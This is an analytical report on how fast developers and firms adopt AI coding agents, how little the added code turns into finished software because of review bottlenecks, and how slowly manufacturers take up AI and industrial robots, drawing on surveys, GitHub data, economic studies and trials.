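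Many more developers use coding agents than use them intensively. In JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents*, based on the same survey, 90% of professional developers used agents at least weekly and 68% used them daily. The share using Claude Code at work rose from 18% in January 2026 to 39% in May–July.

### How reliable the surveys are

JetBrains' 68% for daily use is hard to reconcile with Stack Overflow's 37%. Stack Overflow ran its survey a little earlier and included students, executives and researchers, but the figure was only 40% even among its full-stack developers, who work on every layer of an application. Its respondents may have had a narrower idea of what an "agent" is. JetBrains' figure is probably more representative, because it weighted its results to match the world's developers. But it asked about agents "in one form or another", and such broad wording encourages people to answer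 yes.

Stack Overflow's reported rise in daily use from 14% to 37% also compares two very different samples. *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) had more than 49,000 respondents, and the April 2026 survey had 1,100. The share who used no AI rose from 14% to 21%. It's unlikely that many developers gave up AI during that year, so the second sample probably had a larger share of people who had never used it. If so, the true rise in daily use was larger than 23 percentage points.

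The annual Stack Overflow survey's 2026 results also aren't directly comparable with earlier ones. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that in 2026 Stack Overflow changed both its question about AI tools and how it identifies professional developers. Respondents also volunteer, mostly after seeing the survey on the site, so heavy users of Stack Overflow are more likely to take part.

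*The Hype Meets the Data* (2026) reports that in a survey of 7,258 web developers, the average share of code generated by AI doubled from 28% in 2025 to 56% in 2026. beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey* repeats the organisers' warning that developers who already use AI were more likely to respond. If that bias was about the same in both years, the doubling is more reliable than the 56% figure.

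Developers often still supervise the AI that generates their code. In Stack Overflow's April survey, 63% of respondents rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own, and 60% blocked them from making changes without approval.

Adoption was slower than Amodei forecast but faster than many developers expected. Sonar's respondents predicted that AI would generate or significantly assist 55% of their code in 2026. Agents alone generated 42% by the rescaled JetBrains figures, so the actual share exceeded that prediction if about two fifths of the AI-assisted code had significant help. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 31% used agents at work and another 17% planned to, a total of 48%. By April 2026, 59% were using them.

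Stack Overflow also found that 44% of respondents in software development and 38% in manufacturing used agents daily, though the manufacturing group must be small, since the survey had 1,100 respondents in total. This suggests that programmers at manufacturers have adopted agents almost as readily as programmers elsewhere, so a manufacturer's software team may adopt AI quickly even if its factories don't.

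### Why counts of agents come out too low

Counting agents' traces in code avoids the problems of self-reporting, but it misses a lot. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, a June 2026 census of more than 180 million repositories (stores of a project's code and its history), measures how much. Many adoption studies look for commits from an agent's own account. For Claude Code, that method found 28,154 commits up to autumn 2025. Also searching commit messages for the signature that Claude Code normally adds raised the total to 850,157, so the usual method had found 3.3% of them.

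Some coding agents commit under their own account, some sign the commit message, and one, Aider, adds its name to the developer's. Others work under the developer's name and leave no trace except a settings file. The researchers found settings files for the code editor Cursor in 28,909 projects, but no commits they could attribute to it.

The agents found by searching commits are also almost completely different from those found by searching pull requests. Codex opened 814,522 pull requests in a separate dataset that runs to July 2025, but the census found only 843 Codex commits. Codex usually works in the cloud and submits its changes as a pull request. When a maintainer accepts one, GitHub can squash it into a single commit, which erases the agent's name. Claude Code usually commits directly from the developer's computer, so it had 850,157 commits but only 5,137 pull requests. Searching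 only pull requests would have missed 79% of the projects that the commit search identified as using Claude Code.

The thirtyfold gap applies to one agent and one method, so multiplying every published figure by 30 would be a mistake. The census's own estimate of agents' share of commits already draws on several methods. It covers only the roughly 315,000 projects with at least one detected AI commit, so the share across all open-source projects would be lower. The estimate also misses commits from agents that leave no trace, which makes it too low, and nobody knows which of the two errors is larger.

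### Agents' share of pull requests on GitHub

GitHub, which can see private projects as well as public ones, released *Octoverse* (2026), its annual report on platform activity, on October 28. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026) reports that agents wrote the first draft of 17% of pull requests in March 2026 and more than 40% in September. September's total was 110 million, about six times March's. Growth picked up around June, as models and agent tools improved and more agents ran in the cloud, but GitHub did not single out a cause.

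The 40% is a share of proposed changes, which people may later edit or reject, and it does not measure their quality. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, calls the figure a minimum because GitHub counts only the agents it can detect. About 87% of the pull requests that agents started changed more than one file, compared with 79% of the others. If agents' pull requests are also longer, agents' share of the code is higher than their share of pull requests.

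The published figures suggest that GitHub fails to detect many agents. If 110 million was 40% of September's pull requests, the total was 275 million, of which 165 million had no detected agent. In March, agents started about 18 million of roughly 108 million pull requests (17%), leaving about 90 million with no detected agent. That number therefore grew by about 80% in six months, or by about half if the September share was really 45%. New users may account for some of this growth, but people working unaided are unlikely to have increased their output so much in half a year. Undetected agents probably account for a good deal of it.

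The wording of pull requests also suggests that AI use is widespread. A post by hrbrmstr (2026) quotes an analysis that sorted GitHub pull requests since 2025 into eight groups by vocabulary. One group, full of words familiar to users of coding agents, first appeared in 2026. By the summer it made up 45% of the pull requests that GitHub attributed to humans. If the same share applied in September to the 60% of pull requests without a detected agent, AI contributed to another 27% of all pull requests, bringing the total to about two thirds. This is a rough upper estimate, because some people write their own code and use AI only for the description.

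Estimates of agents' share of activity on GitHub also depend heavily on the measure. In March 2026, agents made 6.7% of commits in the open-source census but started 17% of pull requests in GitHub's own data.

### Fitting a curve to the rise

If adoption follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, GitHub's two figures are enough to calculate its growth rate, k. For a share s, ln(s/(1−s)) rises by k each month, so k is the change in ln(s/(1−s)) between the two dates divided by the number of months between them.

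- In March, s = 0.17 and ln(0.17/0.83) = −1.59.
- In September, s = 0.40 and ln(0.40/0.60) = −0.41.
- The difference is 1.18 over six months, so k is about 0.2 a month.

On this curve, the share of pull requests started by agents takes 4.4/k, or about 22 months, to rise from 10% to 90%. It reached 10% in about December 2025 and would reach 50% in November 2026 and 90% in October 2027.

The leading companies' figures give nearly the same speed. Google's rise from 50% to 75% in about six months implies a k of 0.18, and Anthropic's rise from about 50% to 80% in about seven months implies 0.2. These companies seem to have followed a similar path to GitHub's users, but earlier. Both were at about half in autumn 2025, roughly a year before the GitHub curve reaches half. Professional developers were only eight or nine months behind the companies, at 47% in mid-2026 by JetBrains' measure. Since the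 companies adopt new models almost at once, a gap of 8 to 13 months is a reasonable first estimate of the adoption lag for coding agents. However, this estimate compares lines of code with pull requests and survey answers, and the true lag would be shorter if some agents went undetected.

Amodei's first deadline was September 2025, and the curve for GitHub reaches 90% about 25 months later. Extending Anthropic's curve from 80% in May 2026 takes it to 90% around September 2026, a year after the deadline. By this arithmetic, about half of the delay is because the forecast was too early even for Anthropic, and the other half is adoption lag, the time others take to catch up with Anthropic.

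The curve is only an illustration, because a logistic curve with a fixed ceiling can pass exactly through any two rising points below that ceiling. The fit is therefore no evidence that the rise is logistic. GitHub says growth picked up around June, so the rise was probably not smooth. If the share was still only 20% in June, k has since been about 0.33, and going from 10% to 90% at that rate would take 13 months. The share could also rise without any new users adopting agents, if GitHub got better at detecting agents or existing users had each agent open more pull requests.

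The 100% ceiling is also a guess. Routine bots that update a project's components open pull requests too, and if GitHub includes them in the total, agents can never account for all of it. A curve with a 60% ceiling, for example, fits the March and September figures just as well, with a k of 0.27. The two curves put agents' share in June at 28% and 27%, too close to tell apart. By September 2027, the curve with the lower ceiling has levelled off at 59%, while the other has reached 88%.

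## Has more AI-written code produced more software?

Agents started more than 40% of GitHub's pull requests in September 2026, but somebody usually has to check, merge and release a change before it reaches customers. Pass-through is the share of a productivity gain on one task that shows up in a firm's final output. If developers write 40% more code and their company finishes 10% more features, pass-through is a quarter.

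So far, little of the increase in code has passed through to finished software. In the main studies, finished work rose only about a fifth to two fifths as much as pull requests did. Slow checking of AI's code explains part of the gap. Another part is that writing code was never most of the job, so speeding it up speeds up the whole job by less.

### Before and after at 718 firms

The most detailed evidence on whole companies comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026). They analysed records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. The August 2026 version covers 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The events include commits, pull requests, meetings and updates in Jira, a task-tracking program. The records also show firms' use of GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code.

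The study compares firms that adopted these tools at different times. For example, one firm might adopt agents in January 2025 and a similar firm a year later. If pull requests rose 30% at the first firm during 2025 and 10% at the second, the method would attribute the extra 20 percentage points to agents. This is valid only if pull requests would otherwise have grown at the same rate at both firms. Chen and Stratton argue that timing depends on how long security checks, legal approval and pilots take, which should have little to do with growth. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) supports the idea that procedure affects timing. It reports that a year after a review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still awaiting one.

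Unrecorded use of AI is harder to account for. Developers at a firm recorded as not having adopted agents may use them anyway, or the firm may use a tool missing from the records, such as Codex. Either would make adopters and non-adopters more alike than they appear, and the estimated effects too small.

Coding assistants made little difference. Lines of code rose 12%, commits 9% and pull requests 5%, but only the rise in commits was statistically significant. Agents had clearer effects, raising lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. One reason the increases are so far below the eightfold rise in code per engineer at Anthropic is that they are averages over each firm's engineers, including those who rarely open the tool.

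To measure finished work, Chen and Stratton counted resolved Jira issues. An issue is a single task, such as fixing a bug, and it counts as resolved once the code is in use. They also counted epics, which are whole projects or features. Both counts rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but not by a statistically significant amount. The estimates rule out a rise in output of more than 12%. Teams might have been taking on bigger issues, which a count would miss, so the researchers trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each one. The average predicted time didn't change.

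Firms could also use the gains to employ fewer people, but there is little sign of that either. Chen and Stratton found no significant effect of agents on employment. Their results rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in firms' total staff, but can't rule out a fall of up to 13.8% in engineers. *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (Bessen, 2026) reports that the number of US software developers reached a record 2.5 million in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT came out. That total doesn't show how many developers firms would have hired without AI.

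### The queue for review

Before code goes live, a colleague normally reviews it and either approves it or asks for changes. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) quotes an Ars Technica article on how this review changed in Chen and Stratton's data. After firms adopted agents, the time between opening a pull request and merging it rose 49%. Reviewers left 35% more comments on each request, and the share they sent back for changes nearly doubled. The share of workers who did any reviewing rose 14%.

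Waiting times can grow much faster than the amount of work. Consider the simplest textbook queue, in which changes arrive at random and one reviewer can handle an average of 100 in a 40-hour week. The average time from arrival to approval, in weeks, is

1 / (capacity − arrivals)

With 80 arrivals a week, the time to approval is 1/20 of a working week, or 2 hours. If arrivals rise by 10% to 88, it becomes 1/12 of a week, or 3 hours 20 minutes. That is 67% longer, yet the reviewer also finishes 10% more changes. A longer queue is therefore weak evidence that a firm ships less. The near-doubling of changes sent back is better evidence of a bottleneck, because it means each pull request needs more human work.

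Chen and Stratton released a revision on November 14, with data up to August 2026 and a slightly different set of 655 firms. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that, in the revision, agents raised lines of code by 44%, pull requests by 35.7%, and resolved issues by 13.7%. Chen and Stratton call the increase in resolved issues borderline significant.

That central estimate is above the August version's upper bound. Perhaps better agents and more practice have started to raise firms' output, or the change in the sample changed the result. Either way, an estimate that shifts this much in three months is too unstable to support the claim that agents produce more code but no more software.

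The revision also estimates that firms moved labour from coding to reviewing, with coding labour falling by 22.7% and review labour rising by 43.4%. Pull requests rose by less than review labour, so reviewers handled about 5% fewer of them per hour. Even with the extra review labour, approval took 56.1% longer. Hiring more reviewers may not help quickly, because 82.8% of reviews came from people who already knew the code.

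Woodruff had argued days earlier that most teams respond to large amounts of AI code by approving it without reading it properly. He withdrew that claim after reading the revision, which found no significant change in bug reports per developer. He still has two doubts. Companies that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and the paper has no data on serious outages, for which bug report counts are a poor guide.

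### The bottleneck arithmetic

Even perfect review would leave pass-through well below 100%. The consultancy Bain estimates that writing and testing code takes about 25 to 35% of the development cycle, according to *93 of developers use ai coding tools. productivity hasnt moved*. The rest goes on things like working out what to build, reviewing code, debugging and meetings. The formula that limits how far AI can shorten an adoption lag applies here too. If coding takes a share p of delivery time and AI makes it s times as fast, delivery speed is multiplied by

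1 / (1 − p + p/s)

If coding takes 30% of delivery time, doubling coding speed would make delivery 18% faster (1/0.85). Infinitely fast coding would make it 43% faster (1/0.7). With Bain's range of 25% to 35% for coding's share, that upper limit is between 33% and 54%.

The result changes a lot if AI also affects the later stages. The table assumes that coding takes 30% of the time, review 15%, later testing 15% and everything else 40%. The coding share comes from Bain's range, and the others are illustrative.

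| What AI changes | Time per change, compared with before | Rise in delivery speed |
|---|---|---|
| Coding takes half as long | 85% | 18% |
| Coding takes half as long, but review takes 49% longer | 92% | 8% |
| Coding takes no time | 70% | 43% |
| Coding, review and testing all take half as long | 70% | 43% |
| Coding, review and testing all take no time | 40% | 150% |

In this example, making all three stages twice as fast saves as much time as making coding instant. Doubling coding speed alone saves 15% of the total time, but that saving disappears if review takes twice as long.

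The formula treats delivery as a sequence of steps for one change. A team working on many changes at once can work on others while one waits for review, so a slow review delays the team less than the table suggests.

This formula makes Chen and Stratton's August result less surprising. If agents let engineers write 30% more code in the same coding time, the formula predicts that output will rise only 7%. Their data could rule out only rises above 12%, so they might well have found no significant change even if review had kept up. In the November figures, code rose 44%, which would predict a 10% rise in output if coding time had stayed the same. But coding labour fell, so each hour of coding produced about 86% more code, which raises the prediction to 16%. The estimated rise in output, 13.7%, lies between the two predictions. Much of the gap between code and output is therefore to be expected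 when only one of several stages speeds up.

### From lines of code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found much larger gains in code among individual developers, but the gains again shrank at each later stage. The study followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub through three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task. It compared each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI privately.

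With all three kinds of tool, developers produced 17.3 times as many lines of code, 2.8 times as many commits and 2.5 times as many pull requests. They worked on 1.5 times as many projects and made 1.3 times as many releases, the packaged versions that users install.

These effects are far larger than the ones at Jellyfish's customers, partly because everyone in the treated group was using the tools. People may also pick up an agent just as they start an ambitious project. Demirer and colleagues guard against this by matching on the previous 12 weeks of activity and running the same test on coding tools without AI, but neither method can account for plans that people haven't yet acted on.

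Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers estimated no effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents can't release software directly. The 30% gain in releases therefore combines a 10% gain from autocomplete and a further 20% from agents working alongside the developer. It leaves out any releases that developers made sooner because an agent working alone had done part of the work. A project can also put more into each release without releasing more often.

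Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, meaning that more code is a very poor replacement for the human work that follows it. If code and human effort have equal weight in a stage, its output is

Y = [½X^(−3) + ½H^(−3)]^(−1/3)

Here X is what arrives from the previous stage and H is human effort, both equal to 1 before AI. The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1)/0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If X doubles and H stays the same, Y rises by 21%. Even if X becomes infinite, Y rises by only 26%. If the 21% increase feeds into a second stage of the same kind, that stage's output rises by 9%, and a third stage's rises by 4%. The equal weights are only an example, but they show how three human steps can remove most of the gain from a doubling of code.

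The studies are easiest to compare if we start with pull requests in each. The data in the last row come from Faros AI, which sells engineering analytics, and cover over 10,000 developers in mid-2025.

| Evidence | Rise in pull requests | Rise in finished work | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Stratton, August version, agents | 23% | under 12% (issues) | at most about half |
| November revision, as reported by Woodruff | 35.7% | 13.7% (issues) | 38% |
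| Demirer and colleagues, agents alongside the developer | 65% | 20% (releases) | 31% |
| Faros AI, teams with high AI adoption | 98% (merged) | 21% (tasks) | 21% |

The rows cover different kinds of finished work, so the exact ranking means little. Faros AI's figures are the weakest evidence of causation, since teams that use AI heavily may differ from other teams in many ways.

### METR's trials of individual tasks

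Random assignment avoids the bias that arises when keen developers choose to use AI. METR ran the best-known trial of this kind between February and June 2025, with 16 experienced open-source developers. They listed tasks on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The tools have since changed so much that this result is out of date.

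A second trial began in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones working on over 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase).

METR thinks these estimates are too low, because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Some wouldn't join a study that barred them from using it on half their tasks. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined withheld some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made people less willing to accept the restriction.

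This bias can be large. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand, and AI would save 1 hour on six of them and 8 hours on the other four. Using AI for everything would cut the total from 100 hours to 62, a saving of 38%. If the developer keeps the four tasks where AI helps most out of the trial, it covers only the other six, where AI cuts 60 hours to 54, a saving of only 10%. Randomising which of those six are done with AI can't correct the bias, because the other four are still left out.

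Some developers also abandoned tasks when they had to do them unaided, and others struggled to log their hours because they did unrelated work while an agent ran. METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but that the trial was only very weak evidence of how much. It is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, and assigning some developers to work entirely without AI instead of assigning individual tasks. METR's October assessment of Anthropic looked at how fast the company's models were improving, so it doesn't measure how much AI speeds up developers.

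Even a perfect trial of task times would not show how much of the speedup turns into more software. A developer who spends 18% less time on each task can do 22% more tasks in the same hours, but the extra work still has to get through review.

### What developers and software vendors report

Technical workers think AI has increased the value of their work, but by less than it has increased their speed. In February–April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent put the increase in speed at 3 times. Across three differently worded questions, the median estimates of the increase in value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The gains in speed and value can differ because AI makes some low-value tasks quick enough to be worth doing.

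The median answer to one of the value questions was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, with a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027. The rise is plausible, but the levels are hard to trust. Developers in METR's first trial overestimated AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier overestimates, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents gave at least two answers of 10 times or more. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the value.

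Atlassian, which makes Jira, found that the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Only 28% reported noticeably less friction than before AI. Engineering leaders reported spending more time than developers did managing and correcting AI's output.

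Coding tools probably didn't become less useful in a year when agents improved so much. Developers may have got used to AI and forgotten how long things took without it, or correcting agents may have taken up some of the time saved. A change in who answered could also produce a fall this large. The gap between Atlassian's trend and METR's is a good reason to give little weight to developers' estimates of the time they save.

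DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, was among the first to report a downside to AI coding. *The bottleneck AI coding assistants moved rather than removed* recounts that, in DORA's 2024 research, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower delivery throughput and 7.2% lower stability. DORA blamed larger batches of code, which carry more risk. Those data predate most use of agents. DORA's Nathen Harvey has more recently described AI as an "amplifier" of an organisation's existing strengths and weaknesses. If he is right, an average across hundreds of firms hides some that ship much more software and others that only create problems faster. His description is hard to test unless researchers decide beforehand which firms count as strong.

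Most of these organisations have something to sell. Google sells coding tools, and Atlassian sells software for coordinating the work around coding. When Jellyfish publicised an early version of Chen and Stratton's paper, it asked in the headline where AI's business impact was, and customers might buy its analytics to find out. CircleCI, which runs automated tests and builds, found heavy activity on side copies of code but flat or falling throughput on the main version, according to O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck*. A bottleneck after coding is good for CircleCI's business. Still, Jellyfish reviewed Chen and Stratton's manuscript only to check for proprietary information, and Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern in different data.

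### Whether the bottleneck will last

Pass-through will probably rise as AI takes on more of the later work. *Agentic Code Review* reports that GitHub's Copilot has done more than 60 million code reviews, a tenfold increase in under a year, and that an agent takes part in more than a fifth of reviews on GitHub. But firms can adopt AI review without relying on it much. In the August version of Chen and Stratton's paper, about 80% of firms used some form of AI review by March 2026, though people still wrote more than three quarters of the review comments.

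In the November revision's simulation, if review continues at its current pace, software output rises 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding, output rises 341.4%. The exact percentages deserve little confidence, because the model projects five years ahead from a short record of agents. By the bottleneck formula, output can rise 341.4%, to 4.4 times its old level, only if the work that AI doesn't speed up takes less than 23% of the original time. Meetings and decisions about what to build could easily take more than that.

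Anthropic's experience suggests that the bottleneck may move from writing code to checking it. In June 2026 Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code, said that writing code and tests rarely slowed her team down any more, and that the constraints had become checking that the code worked, reviewing it and keeping it secure. Firms elsewhere may also still be in the early, flat part of a productivity J-curve, in which people move to review before productivity rises.

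If the low pass-through is temporary, finished work should catch up with pull requests over the next year or two at the firms that adopted agents first. Approval times should fall too, but that alone would prove little. Woodruff points out that a manager can speed up approval by giving reviewers smaller changes and better tests, or by letting one model sign off another's work. The two look the same in approval figures for months, so telling them apart would take records of outages and of how often firms undo a change. If finished work stays flat even where AI does most of the review, and those records show no rise in failures, the constraint is probably deciding what to build or finding people who want it.

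There are already signs of a shortage of users. Demirer and colleagues tracked new software on Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps has risen broadly since mid-2025, most sharply on the App Store and the Chrome Web Store. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen on any of the four, and a larger share fail to attract even a modest audience. Many may be poor, or good ones may take longer to attract users. The data also exclude software that companies build for themselves or sell to other businesses, where a customer may be waiting for a feature before anyone writes it.

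## How fast do factories adopt AI software and industrial robots?

Manufacturers' programmers use coding agents almost as readily as programmers elsewhere, but few manufacturers use AI to make things. In late 2025, about 12% of US manufacturing firms used AI for any purpose, and only about 5% used it to produce goods. Factories worldwide installed about 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 13% fewer than the robot industry's association had forecast in 2022. All the growth in installations since 2022 has been in China.

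### AI use among US manufacturers

In the Census Bureau survey, which is sent to about 1.2 million businesses, 18% of US firms used AI (32% weighted by employees). The rate was 19.8% in the two weeks to May 3, 2026, according to Grundy and Breaux, with 39.7% in the information sector and about 14% in retail. Bonney and colleagues place manufacturing among the lagging sectors, along with retail and wholesale.

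Of the firms that use AI, 52% use it for sales and marketing, 45% for strategy and business development, and 41% for IT. They use it least for production, distribution and sourcing, the functions that matter most to a factory.

In November 2025, the Census Bureau changed its survey question from whether businesses use AI to produce goods or services to whether they use it in any business function. This makes it hard to track manufacturing over time, but helps separate AI use on the factory floor from use in the office. The jump Allen reports for manufacturing implies a rate of about 4.7% under the old question and 12.2% under the new one, so roughly three in five manufacturers that use AI seem to use it only outside production. In professional services, where the product is often a document, the rate rose from about 23% to 33%, so only about a third of the firms using AI used it solely outside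 production. These splits are rough because the standard errors for a single sector range from 1 to 3 percentage points, according to Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank.

The AI supplement drew about 117,000 answers despite a response rate of about 10%, enough to make random error small in the national figures. But a large sample doesn't correct for differences between firms that reply and firms that don't. If AI users were one and a half times as likely to reply as other firms, the true rate of AI use would be about 13% instead of 18%. If they were two thirds as likely, it would be about 25%.

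Mandatory surveys reduce this problem. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used one that covered about 28,500 manufacturing plants, 22.8% of which reported some AI use in 2021. That is nearly twice the rate for manufacturing firms four years later. Factories are unlikely to have given up AI in the meantime, so the gap probably comes from differences between the surveys. A company with 30 plants counts once in a survey of firms and up to 30 times in a survey of plants, and the plant survey defined AI broadly enough to include any machine that learns about its surroundings and makes predictions or decisions.

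| Date | Who | What counts as use | Rate in US manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Firms | Any of five technologies in production, including machine vision and automated guided vehicles | about 12% |
| 2021 | Plants | Any AI | 22.8% |
| Autumn 2025, old question | Firms | AI in producing goods or services | about 5% |
| Late 2025, new question | Firms | AI in any business function | about 12% |
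| November 2025 | Workers | Generative AI for work | about 40% |

The 2017 figure comes from *AI Adoption in America* (McElheran, Li and colleagues, 2023). Manufacturing and information were then the two leading sectors, at about 12% each. Manufacturing now lags, probably in large part because people now use "AI" to mean language models, which are mostly useful for office work, rather than technologies like machine vision and guided vehicles, which are useful in factories.

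The figure for workers follows from Allen's report that generative AI use in manufacturing grew by 14.5 points, or 58%, in the year to November 2025. That was the fastest growth among the five large industries he compared, and it brought manufacturing workers close to the national average of 41%. These workers include engineers, managers and office staff, so they can adopt AI at an ordinary pace while production lines hardly change.

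### What firms expected

In a July 2026 working paper for the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, Tina Highfill and Jon Samuels compared firms' six-month expectations in the Census survey with what firms later reported. Adoption was slower than firms expected at first, then briefly faster, and more recently has been close to expectations.

According to TechInformed, a technology news site, firms in the third quarter of 2023 expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter within six months, and it grew by 14%. So few firms used AI then that the forecast was off by only roughly half a percentage point. Goldschlag puts the rate at 4.6% at the start of 2024, which means firms had expected about 5%. TechInformed also reports that in the fourth quarter of 2025, over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in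 the second quarter of 2026. That is a little above the 19.8% for early May, so either use rose quickly in the following weeks or the two calculations differ.

US firms' AI adoption can therefore fairly be called slower than expected in 2023, but not in 2025 or early 2026. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) states that AI adoption had lagged expectations, but it cites Census research from 2024, which could only cover the early period. In late 2025, firms in professional services and finance were still underestimating how much their own AI use would grow.

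The meaning of the phrase also depends on whose expectations it refers to. A firm predicting its own use six months ahead knows its budget and plans, while Amodei had no such knowledge about the world's programmers. Even the firms' predictions are accurate partly because individual errors cancel out in the total. If four firms in a hundred expect to start using AI and don't, and four others start without having planned to, the total is right even though eight firms were wrong.

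Goldschlag found that in November 2025 manufacturers expected their rate of AI use to rise by 5 to 6 percentage points in six months, compared with about 4 points for all firms. If they were right, manufacturing reached 17 or 18% in mid-2026, about where the whole economy had been six months earlier. That lag would be small, but the rate counts any use of AI, which for most manufacturers means use in the office.

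### Early losses at plants that adopted AI

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* also has the best evidence on what AI does inside factories. McElheran and colleagues linked two Census surveys, for 2017 and 2021, to performance records for tens of thousands of manufacturing businesses. They built an index of how much each plant used AI and compared it with total factor productivity, the output a plant gets from a given amount of labour, equipment and materials. After controlling for many other differences between plants, they found that a plant one standard deviation higher on the index was 1.33% less productive.

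Plants that choose AI may still differ from other plants in ways nobody recorded. To account for this, the researchers used instrumental variables, a method that isolates adoption caused by a separate factor, in this case whether a lack of AI expertise had hindered adoption at the plant. Among plants whose decision depended on expertise, AI lowered productivity by roughly 44%.

Few plants could survive a loss like that for long, and McElheran and colleagues don't think it applies to digitally advanced plants that would have adopted AI anyway. The method can also magnify small errors, because it divides a difference in productivity by a difference in adoption. If having the expertise raises adoption by 5 percentage points, and something unrelated to AI makes the same plants 1% less productive, the estimate would be off by 20 percentage points. The direction of the effect is more reliable than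 its size, since the researchers found an average loss with several methods.

In the usual account of the productivity J-curve, much of the early dip comes from investment that statisticians don't count. McElheran and colleagues think that in factories, real disruption matters more than uncounted investment. Plants that used more AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut jobs, as one would expect if managers were rearranging production.

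Older plants suffered most of the losses. About half of their loss came from abandoning management practices that had worked well, such as lean manufacturing, in which a plant keeps little stock, responds to orders as they come in, and lets workers deal with problems as they arise. McElheran and colleagues describe AI as mainly a tool for prediction, and managers who begin to rely on forecasts may build up stock and neglect the routines for responding to orders. McElheran told MIT Sloan that AI "isn't plug-and-play" and that the changes it requires cause friction, especially at established firms.

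Younger plants did better. Those whose AI use was one standard deviation higher had about 2% more growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021. Among firms of all ages, greater AI use was associated with 0.8% growth in employment over four years, while employment across manufacturing fell by 1.5%. So the job cuts came early, and many of the firms later grew.

These gains apply only to businesses that survived. If 100 plants with equal output adopt AI, and 10 then close while the other 90 each raise output by 5%, the group's total output falls by 5.5% even though every survivor gained. The researchers also don't know in which year each plant adopted AI, so they can't tell how long the dip lasts.

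The instrumental-variables method put labour productivity 40% higher at plants that did not use AI themselves but belonged to companies that used it elsewhere. This estimate should be read with the same caution as the 44% loss. If it is roughly right, a company can gain from AI even if the plant that installs it loses.

The performance data end in 2022, so almost all of them predate ChatGPT. A newer system that needs less training on each plant's own data might cause a smaller dip. But much of the loss came from changing how the plant worked, which a better model would still require.

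### Robot installations and forecasts

Statistics on industrial robots, the programmable arms and similar machines that factories use, go back much further than statistics on AI. They come from the International Federation of Robotics, an association whose members include robot makers. Its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that the number of robots at work rose 9% in 2025 to 5 million, more than twice as many as seven years earlier. Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur* reports the association's November figures for robot density, the number of robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers.

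| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% | 193 |
| United States | about 38,500 | +12% | 323 |
| Japan | 36,200 | −19% | 452 |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% | 1,066 |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% | 469 |
| World | over 600,000 | +11% | 152 |

Robot installations in the European Union as a whole fell 11% (Popa, 2026, *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*). Factories outside China installed about 263,000 robots in 2022 and about 246,000 in 2025, a fall of 6%.

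Robot densities from different years' reports are not comparable. The previous report gave averages of 177 for the world and 204 for Asia in 2024. The new one gives 152 for the world and 144 for Asia in 2025, although the number of robots rose. China's density is now based on employment figures from its national economic census. These figures probably count more workers than the old ones did, which would lower the averages for China, Asia and the world.

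The International Federation of Robotics' forecasts have mostly been too high. The table below uses its *President's Report* from 2018, a 2019 outlook quoted in Drives & Controls, its *World Robotics 2022*, and the *World Robotics 2023* and *World Robotics 2025* reports by its statistics director, Müller.

| Forecast made in | Year forecast | Forecast installations | Actual installations | Difference |
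|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2021 | 625,000 | 526,000 | −16% |
| 2019 | 2022 | 584,000 | 553,000 | −5% |
| 2022 | 2023 | 614,000 | 541,000 | −12% |
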